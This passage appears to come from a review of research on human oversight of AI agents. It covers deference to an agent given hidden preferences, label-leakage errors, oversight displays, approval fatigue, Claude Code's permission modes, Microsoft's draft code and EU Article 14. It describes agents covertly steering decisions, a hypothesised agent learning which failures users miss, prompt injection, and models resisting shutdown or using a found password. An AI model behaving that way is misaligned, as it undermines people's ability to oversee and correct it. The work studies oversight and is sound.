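For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flip and had the final say on everything.

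On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. Some would have chosen that option anyway, so the coin's effect was smaller. If people choose an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% when the agent favours the alternative, the coin shifts the choice by 72 percentage points, the effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report. Assuming that nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

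According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial, on 77% of decisions the agent stated a preference before the participant had taken a position. On 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants had taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

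The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, where its assigned preference shifted the choice by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier decisions affected whether the estimated gain was large enough for the board. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An official who reserves only the final decision on a bus report may therefore be choosing after the agent's assumptions have largely determined the answer.

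### Deference without error

Participants showed deference, meaning they let the agent's preference settle a choice. Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output, so measuring it requires a right answer. In this trial both options were defensible, so following the agent was no more a mistake than refusing. The break-even model can't be used to evaluate these choices either, because it requires the probability that the agent is right. The 86% figure is therefore evidence about who decided, but it doesn't measure whether the reports got better or worse.

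Deference can still matter to the people who rely on a report. Suppose an agent could compare buses by cost per kilometre or per passenger, and argues only for cost per kilometre. Every figure may be correct, but the recommendation depends on a choice that nobody at the department really made. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who looks only for errors will miss this.

The problem grows when many organisations use the same model. When the agent had no assigned preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten transport departments could each hire an experienced analyst, reach the same conclusion, and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

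Participants said little about the agent's influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants correctly recalled most of what they had decided, and that just over half saw the final recommendation as more theirs than the agent's. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. No participant suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences.

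Participants were not necessarily hiding anything, since people who justify a choice usually give reasons for it and may see no need to say who suggested them. They may also have repeated an argument because it convinced them. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along, but in either case the coin determined which argument they heard. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

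Experience, self-rated expertise, education and scepticism about AI did not reliably protect people from this influence, though a trial of 50 people could easily be too small to detect a moderate difference. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a similar result from older research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one hears. When researchers changed the listed prices of houses, estate agents with years of experience shifted their valuations as much as students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly denied it.

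Deferring to the agent may also have been reasonable, since someone who sees it do competent work has some reason to accept its advice on a close call. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The same collaboration can greatly reduce errors while leaving the person with little influence over the judgements.

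Herdağdelen and colleagues also acknowledge limits that make the 86% hard to apply elsewhere. They used a single task with synthetic data and told the agent to take sides, which an ordinary agent may do less consistently. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years of professional analysis experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. A transport official who has worked with buses for a decade might well resist more often, particularly on questions about the city.

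### Finishing the work or checking it

Letting an agent decide is more dangerous when its usual answer is wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company, including data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, working on such a task. Participants had 30 minutes to do an assignment from a real hiring process for data scientists, using GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and thought aloud as they worked.

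The assignment was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as participants were told in the instructions, so they needed a sensible substitute. An agent given only the instructions tends to make an error called label leakage. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from working hours. The model will look very accurate, but only because the agent used working hours to define the label. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

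Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on how the participants rated their own data science skills and experience. They scored the completeness and validity of each person's work and how well the person understood it. The averages for validity and understanding leave out a few people who had produced too little to score.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
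| Produced working code with example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain what their model used to make predictions | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Realised that their model was circular | 2 | 0 |

Experts more often explored the data, split the problem into parts and questioned the agent's output, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted the result. Two designers submitted complete work but scored zero for understanding, because they did not realise that data was missing and could not explain their own model. One of them later said that "to complete the task well is a different question entirely". A data scientist understood everything but finished only an eighth of the task.

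Expertise did not help people who never looked at the work. Three of the eight experts also scored zero for understanding. One of them knew enough to spot the circular model and had full power to reject it, but handed the whole job to three subagents (agents that work for the main one) and ran out of time before reading the result.

Ma and colleagues could score how well 18 of their 20 participants understood their own work. The seven who understood it best had completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven. The work of those seven was also somewhat more valid, at 62% against 51%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers report that people who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Because the participants were few and all from one company, they present this as a hypothesis for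 larger studies.

The time limit probably made it harder to both check the work and finish it. Job applicants had several days for the same assignment, without AI, and an expert with a whole afternoon might have done both. A complete analysis also has little value if it is wrong, and a company that acted on a finished but circular model could end up worse off than one that received half a notebook and a warning about the data.

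People's feelings about the agent were a poor guide to the quality of their work. Those who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in what they produced (correlation 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid, much as people who left more errors in their cover letters felt no less in control. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was also only weakly related to how much they delegated. An AI grader sometimes missed label leakage, as the participants had. Human experts checked its 160 preliminary scores and corrected 15, mostly for this reason. A second AI may therefore also miss what the first one's user overlooks.

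### What people see of an agent's work

People who want to check an agent's work need to be able to find its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of this problem, each with twelve people. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, and most got the aquarium calculation wrong despite the system's extensive controls. The screen showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once, which many said they would want to do in practice.

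People found all this information long, repetitive and hard to use, and those who looked away had difficulty catching up. Five of ten attempts to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe website were wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to the relevant recipes. One person who was ordering a pizza added two side dishes. The log listed three items in the basket and the person believed it, although the browser, also on the screen, showed only two.

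The second study showed people finished tasks in three different displays and asked them to judge whether the agent's answer was right. People detected the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, which they also liked least. A display that linked claims to their sources did moderately well. The best and most popular display listed the task's requirements so that people could check the answer against each one.

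The flowchart failed, and people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process. A reasonable process can still go wrong at one step, as when the agent opens the right page and reads the wrong number. Yet people also felt lost when a display showed too little of the process. They also had trouble seeing what the agent had left out, such as sources it never opened. In the bus report, a list of the studies the agent used would not show the official that there was a maintenance study it could not read.

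The third study, described earlier, tested a display based on this idea. The display saved people time but hardly improved their accuracy, so the department should not assume that a clearer display also makes the official's approval more reliable.

Participants in the first study also changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working. A record of the agent's actions can't show whether the result meets a requirement the person has only just thought of. The researchers therefore expect human review to remain important even as models improve.

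### How agents may wear down their supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these difficulties get worse with use, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start with approval fatigue, in which people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users also get less practice at the task because the agent does more of it, which leads to the same decline in skill that Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

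The last step in the argument is that developers may treat approval as a sign of success when they train later agents, so careless approval would count as much as careful approval. Training could then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people accept easily, which would weaken oversight further. An agent might even learn which failures its user is unlikely to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues report no new experiments, and the evidence they cite is stronger for some steps than for others. Many experiments have found that people accept wrong suggestions from machines, and that seeing a suggestion first makes them more likely to agree with it. The evidence about agents is newer and includes developers' own accounts of losing touch with the code they review. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed lower brain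 connectivity, but this does not show that they became worse at catching an agent's mistakes. The training loop is possible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it. Mitchell and colleagues also call for developers to give the needs of human supervisors the same importance as the abilities of agents. This is a position about priorities, and it could be right even if the long-term decline turns out to be small.

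Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission, according to the newsletter writer mvidmar. This could reflect approval fatigue, but careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Yan's experiment is more informative because it included a known number of unwanted actions. People who reviewed every action still let through roughly 40% of the unwanted ones. This result does not show that fatigue caused the misses, because it does not compare people's attention early and late in the day.

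There is better evidence that people learn less when an AI does the work. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when people used the AI for explanations instead of delegating the work to it. This supports the worry that a new official who learns the job alongside an agent may never acquire the knowledge to supervise it, but it is not evidence that experienced officials lose knowledge they already have.

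Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The second objection is that clearer explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are needed, but note that people seldom study them closely and that an explanation can be wrong or make a bad answer more convincing. The display experiments give this reply some support. The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that such AI does not exist yet, and that training on human preferences cannot fix the problem if people prefer fluent and agreeable answers. The first reply is the least secure,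 because only studies that follow the same people for months could show whether they adapt or decline.

Few studies of oversight last as long as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors supervising an AI learning assistant in a university statistics course. The tutors read students' conversations with the assistant and commented on how it should have behaved. The researchers identified problems in the tutors' work through workshops, twelve weekly meetings and four rounds of questionnaires. They then redesigned the interface, and the tutors used the new version for the final weeks of the semester.

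The tutors' corrections did not yet change the assistant that students were using, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback first. A redesigned interface could make a long conversation easier to read or a comment easier to write, but it could not make the assistant respond to the corrections. The new interface also arrived at the end of the semester, so its effects are hard to separate from those of practice. The study focuses on the nature of the work and how tutors perceived it, and oversight that tutors find more satisfying would not necessarily catch more of the assistant's mistakes.

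### Remedies and the tests so far

Passi and Singh divide oversight into auditing the finished work, monitoring the agent while it runs, and steering it. Most proposed remedies are meant to make one of these tasks less tiring or harder to do carelessly.

**Fewer and better-placed approvals.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent may do without permission, letting it finish a sensible unit of work before a person reviews it all together, and leaving routine checks to software. The bus official might approve all the cost assumptions at once instead of answering a separate request for each search. Fewer requests alone may not be enough. In Yan's trial, people whose rules reduced the number of requests still approved most of the unwanted actions they saw. The content of the request may matter more. Mitchell and colleagues propose that an agent could offer alternatives at important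 points instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that the agent could give the best case for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving its own, but their trial did not test either change.

Some designs add friction to make people think before they continue. A person might have to write down their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. This could prevent the agent from anchoring them, but the 60% of switches in the farming trial suggest that people would often abandon the view they wrote down. Those switches might sometimes be improvements, so a test would need tasks with right answers as well as close calls.

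The evidence for making people explain what they accept is more direct. DEPT, a digital agency, describes a 2026 experiment in which novice programmers had to explain AI-written code before they could add it to their program. Their programs worked about as well as those of novices who could use the AI freely. When both groups later had to take over and maintain the code without AI, 39% of those who had explained it failed, compared with 77% of the others. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so people may turn off such requirements if they can.

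**Displays built for checking.** The list of requirements in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* is the only remedy here that researchers tested directly on people looking for an agent's errors. It made checking faster, but the study had only twelve participants, and its results are consistent with either a useful gain in accuracy or a small loss. A larger trial should also record how often people reject correct answers, because people would catch more errors if a display simply made them suspicious of everything.

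**Breaks, rotation and separate roles.** Organisations can limit how long people supervise an agent, have them do some of the work unaided, and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit from approving its output. These ideas come largely from older research on automation and human attention. They work even when a tired reviewer does not notice that their judgement has slipped. Trials with AI agents are still needed to establish how often people should take a break or practise without help.

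**Planted errors.** An organisation can also test its reviewers by adding known errors to an agent's work and counting how many they catch, to estimate *d* in the break-even model. It should also count the correct items they spoil, to estimate *f*. Small tests give only rough estimates. If the transport department planted 20 errors and the official caught 10, the official's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 30% and 70%. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

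A department cannot use planted errors to detect deference when both options are defensible, but it could adapt the coin flip from the farming trial. In a training exercise that officials had agreed to, the agent would argue for one of two ways of comparing buses, chosen at random, and the department would check how often officials chose the one it argued for. If they nearly always did, the department could make the agent present the case for each option, then repeat the exercise with a different decision.

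## Product design, guidelines, law and records of real use

Companies that sell AI agents decided how much control to offer without waiting for trials. Their products already include several ways to approve, stop or reverse an agent's work, and usage records show which ones people choose.

### Controls in current agents

By default, Claude Code, the coding agent from the farming trial, asks for approval before it writes any file or runs any command on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This is safe, but a developer cannot start a large task and walk away. Users can therefore choose other approval settings, and competing coding agents offer similar choices.

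| Control | How it works | What the person controls |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The agent proposes a plan and waits | The goal as the agent understands it, and the main steps |
| Permission prompt | The agent asks before a particular action | One step |
| Interruption | The person stops the agent while it works | The remaining steps, and the goal if they change it |
| Undo | The person restores an earlier version | The result, where it is reversible |
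| Automatic approval | The agent acts without asking | The goal and the result, but few of the steps |

Permission prompts depend on the type of action, so they are better at protecting a computer than at improving a report. If the transport official used Claude Code with its default settings, the agent would ask before saving the cost table. It would not have to ask before choosing between two price lists it had already opened, because that choice changes no files. The official could read every request carefully and never learn that there were two lists. Plan approval is more likely to reveal the choice, but only if the agent knows about both lists before it starts work.

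Claude Code saves checkpoints of the files it edits, so a developer can go back to an earlier version. Checkpoints can't undo effects outside those files, such as an email that the recipient has already read.

Anthropic describes auto mode as a middle path between constant permission prompts and none. Before each action, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks whether the action might be destructive, such as deleting many files at once. The user still sets the goal, but software approves most of the steps. Users can also skip permission checks entirely, which Anthropic advises against outside an isolated environment.

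The developer Simon Willison thinks auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But in 11% of the cases he discusses, it would not have prevented the harmful action. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. The automated reviewer in Yan's trial also missed a lot. Such reviewers look for dangerous actions, so they would pass a report with the wrong diesel price.

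### Guidelines from Google and Microsoft

Google's People + AI Guidebook, first published in 2019, advises designers to automate tasks that people cannot do or find boring, repetitive or dangerous. It recommends augmentation, where people keep doing the task with help from AI, when they enjoy the task, feel responsible for the outcome, face high stakes, or have preferences that are hard to communicate.

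Only the last of these reasons is mainly about output quality. An official who can't fully explain what the council wants has a good chance of improving the agent's draft. High stakes could justify control either because a person might catch a serious error or because they might have to answer for it. Enjoyment and responsibility are reasons to keep people involved even if the product gets slightly worse.

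Microsoft's 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, also from 2019, predate today's chatbots and agents. Eric Horvitz co-wrote them, and several continue the ideas behind LookOut. Under the guidelines, an AI service should be easy to call up, dismiss and correct. When it is unsure what the user wants, it should do less or ask.

The researchers tested the guidelines by having 49 design practitioners look for examples of them in 20 existing products. This showed whether designers could understand and apply the guidelines, but not whether products that follow them help people do better work. The guideline on easy correction is probably the most useful for quality, because it lets users quickly fix mistakes once they notice them.

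Microsoft's more recent guidance, a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* published in September 2026, instead sets limits on the company's own models. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the models may not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, conceal their actions, or expand the goals an operator has given them. It also reports that any agents they delegate work to must accept limits at least as strict. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail at the task rather than work around the rules.

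This rule puts human control first, even when that makes the output worse. Suppose the agent writing the bus report needs depot records that it has no permission to open, and finds a password in a shared folder. Under the draft, it should not use the password, even if the council then gets an incomplete report. The justification is safety. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes Microsoft as calling control of superintelligent AI "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced".

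The draft also divides control among several parties. Its red lines forbid help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and neither users nor operators can override them. The code also takes priority over a user's preferences. The official could therefore direct the agent only within limits that Microsoft had set. The company opened a six-week public consultation and plans to use a revised version of the draft to guide development from 2027, so it is too early to know how well models will follow it.

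### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also justifies oversight mainly by safety and rights. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

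- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

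"High-risk" systems are either AI for listed purposes in areas such as recruitment, education, credit, policing and border control, or AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. An agent that drafts a department's report on diesel buses would probably fall outside both groups. If the same department used AI to rank applicants for driving jobs, Article 14 would apply.

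The Act originally set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2027 for the regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 requires the ability to oversee a system but sets no standard for the quality of the joint result. A different article of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but that requirement applies to the AI system itself. An organisation could therefore comply with Article 14 even if its reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected. Article 14 contains a warning about relying too much on AI but none about rejecting good advice, which was the more common mistake among doctors in the seven clinical studies described earlier.

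Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this two-person rule for policing, migration and border control.

### A quarter of a million conversations

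Rules about what people must be able to do don't determine how people and AI divide the work in practice. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 249,834 conversations with Claude from late April and early May 2026. They came from the Claude.ai chatbot, so they exclude agents such as Claude Code. To protect privacy, Anthropic used an automated system to label the conversations according to the researchers' definitions, and gave the researchers only summaries and totals for groups of conversations.

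One of the labels was human agency, which the researchers define as the control and responsibility that people keep in completing a task. The scale has five levels:

1. The AI acts alone.
2. The AI needs minimal human input.
3. The person and the AI are equal partners.
4. The person leads and the AI assists.
5. The person has complete control.

The fourth level accounted for 72% of conversations, and the first two together for 18.2%. Everyone used much the same means of control, a chat window, so these levels describe how far people led the work, which is closer to initiative than to user control.

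The AI did most of the work (levels 1 and 2) in 58.7% of conversations about making presentations, 53.3% of those about converting documents and 42.9% of those about creating spreadsheets. It did so in 4.9% of conversations about personal medical guidance and 4.2% of those about fixing consumer hardware. Shao and colleagues suggest that people delegate more when the output is easy to specify and errors are easy to catch.

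The type of product probably matters too. A chatbot can finish a slide deck, but only the person can take a pill or plug in a cable. A low share of autonomous work in medical conversations is therefore weak evidence that people supervise the advice carefully. How much people led varied across the whole range within nearly every type of task, so the task alone does not explain it.

The researchers sorted tasks into four tiers of stakes, based on whether errors could be undone, who would see the work and how much harm it could do. Of the conversations with a task the system could assess, 44% were consequential and another 12% were high-stakes. High-stakes conversations were almost twice as long as those about the most trivial tasks (12.4 turns against 6.5). People made their requests more precise as the stakes rose, but they broke the work into parts most often on consequential tasks and slightly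 less often on high-stakes ones. Few people seem to recreate step-by-step approval themselves when the stakes are highest.

The share of people who used the AI's output unchanged fell as the stakes rose, from 21% in the lowest tier to 13% in the highest. The share who substantially reworked it rose from 46% to 60% on consequential tasks, then fell to 52% on high-stakes ones. There, more people asked for explanations or further detail instead (21%, compared with 11% in the tier below).

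Shao and colleagues interpret this last shift in two ways. In their results, they describe people scrutinising the output before relying on it, but in their conclusion they warn that oversight may weaken where it matters most. The totals are consistent with both interpretations, because someone who asks what a clause in a lease means may be checking the AI's advice or preparing to accept it, and the record ends before they sign the lease.

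### Friction and recovery

About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, which the researchers define as anything that slows a person's progress towards their goal. The model alone caused 38.6% of these cases, mostly because it lacked an ability the task needed. Users alone caused 19.4%, nearly always by leaving out details. In the remaining 42%, problems on both sides compounded each other, as when someone made a vague request and the model misread it.

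Friction can be useful if it leads to clarification, a better result or learning. It was common and often productive in topics such as software debugging and brand design. Topics of this kind made up a larger share of consequential and high-stakes tasks than of topics overall. People tried to solve the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction. Challenging the model's reasoning led to a productive outcome in 81.5% of cases, and correcting a factual error did so in 76.8%. Rewording a request was less successful, and left people confused, delayed or stuck in 19.8% of cases.

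These figures support the idea that people discover and explain what they want during the work. They are weaker evidence that corrections improve the product, because the automated system judged productivity from the conversation alone and nobody checked the finished contract or program. If a model wrongly changed its answer after a user challenged it, the exchange could still look productive. Errors that nobody notices may also cause no friction, so the professionals who submitted circular models in Ma and colleagues' study could have left records that showed very little of it.

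The AI system's labels need some caution. For each label, the researchers compared the system's choices with their own on ten conversations. Initial accuracy was 56%, and they revised the instructions until the system got all ten right. That perfect score came from the same conversations they had used to revise the instructions, and even a perfect score on ten new ones would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 70%. Large differences, such as 58.7% against 4.2%, are more trustworthy than small ones.

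### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Software can record human control over agents more directly, by counting each approval and interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses such records from late 2025 and early 2026. A "turn" in the table is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
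|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they stop approving every action the agent takes and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. New users may approve each action because that is the default. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

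People who interrupt more often don't necessarily catch more errors. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they add context or corrections this way in only about 3% of turns. In some of these cases, a newer user might have refused the action at a permission prompt instead.

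The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. This result is more encouraging than that of *ProSoftArena*, where agents rarely asked for help even when they were failing. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The agent also controls which decisions the user gets to consider, because it chooses what to ask.

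Anthropic also analysed almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67%) than for simple ones (87%). The involvement figures are upper limits, because the AI that labelled the actions sometimes recorded a person's involvement where there was none.

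People in the chatbot study engaged more as the stakes rose, which seems to suggest the opposite, but stakes are different from complexity. A one-line change to a payment system can be simple and very costly to get wrong, while a complicated hobby project may harm nobody. Approving each step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic thinks that people allow agents less autonomy than the agents can handle. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 45 minutes in January 2026, a threshold that had nearly doubled in three months. By contrast, the research organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

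Anthropic accepts that the two measures are not directly comparable. The success rate also matters, because at 50% accuracy the reviewer from the break-even model, who fixes half of the errors and spoils a tenth of the correct work, would raise accuracy to 70%, so supervising an agent at that level does not waste its abilities.

Anthropic uses its findings to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It prefers rules about whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, which is largely the approach of Article 14. Its records show that experienced users often turn approvals off, but the records contain no comparison of harm with and without them. In Yan's trial, approving each action blocked more unwanted activity than setting rules in advance. Anthropic also has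 a commercial interest in the question, because mandatory approvals would make its agents less convenient.

Other evidence fits parts of this account. Anthropic cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. It also cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by people. OpenAI's figures on its own researchers, described earlier, suggest that people still often step in on long tasks. These measures are too different to show whether one company's users exercise more control than another's.

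### Why usage records cannot isolate the effect of control

People choose how much control to take based partly on the difficulty of the task and their own skill, so a link between control and good results can be misleading. Suppose the transport department keeps records of 200 reports, and officials usually choose final review for easy reports and step-by-step approval for hard ones.

| | Good reports with final review | Good reports with step-by-step approval |
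|---|---|---|
| Easy reports | 81 of 90 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Hard reports | 4 of 10 (40%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| All reports | 85 of 100 (85%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

Step-by-step approval does better by 10 percentage points on both easy and hard reports, but appears 30 points worse overall because officials used it mostly for hard ones. Approval could also appear better than it is, if the most careful officials prefer it and also write clearer instructions and know more about buses.

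Anthropic's records of its own staff show that Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Newer models came out during those months, and a better agent would succeed more often and need less help even if every intervention was still useful. The figures therefore don't show that stepping in less improved the work.

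Analysts can compare tasks of similar difficulty, but only if the records measure difficulty well. Anthropic uses an AI model's estimates of complexity, and Shao and colleagues use similar estimates of stakes. Neither is likely to capture everything a person knows about the task, such as an official's private doubts about a supplier's figures. The records also omit work done elsewhere. People may edit a chatbot's answer after the conversation ends, and a company may review an agent's output in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

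A company could learn more by assigning default settings at random. Half of its new users might start by approving every action and half by approving only the plan, and all of them could switch. Analysts would compare the groups by starting setting, even if people switched later, because only the starting setting was assigned at random. They would also need a measure of quality from outside the session, such as whether the code passed independent tests and was still in use a month later.

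The difference between the groups would understate the effect of approving every action if many people switched from their default setting. Suppose 70% of the first group and 30% of the second approved every action, and the first group produced 2 percentage points more working code. The default would have changed the behaviour of about 40% of users, so the gain among them would be about 5 points (2 divided by 0.4). This assumes that the default affected the code only by changing whether people approved every action, and that it did not push anyone towards the opposite setting.
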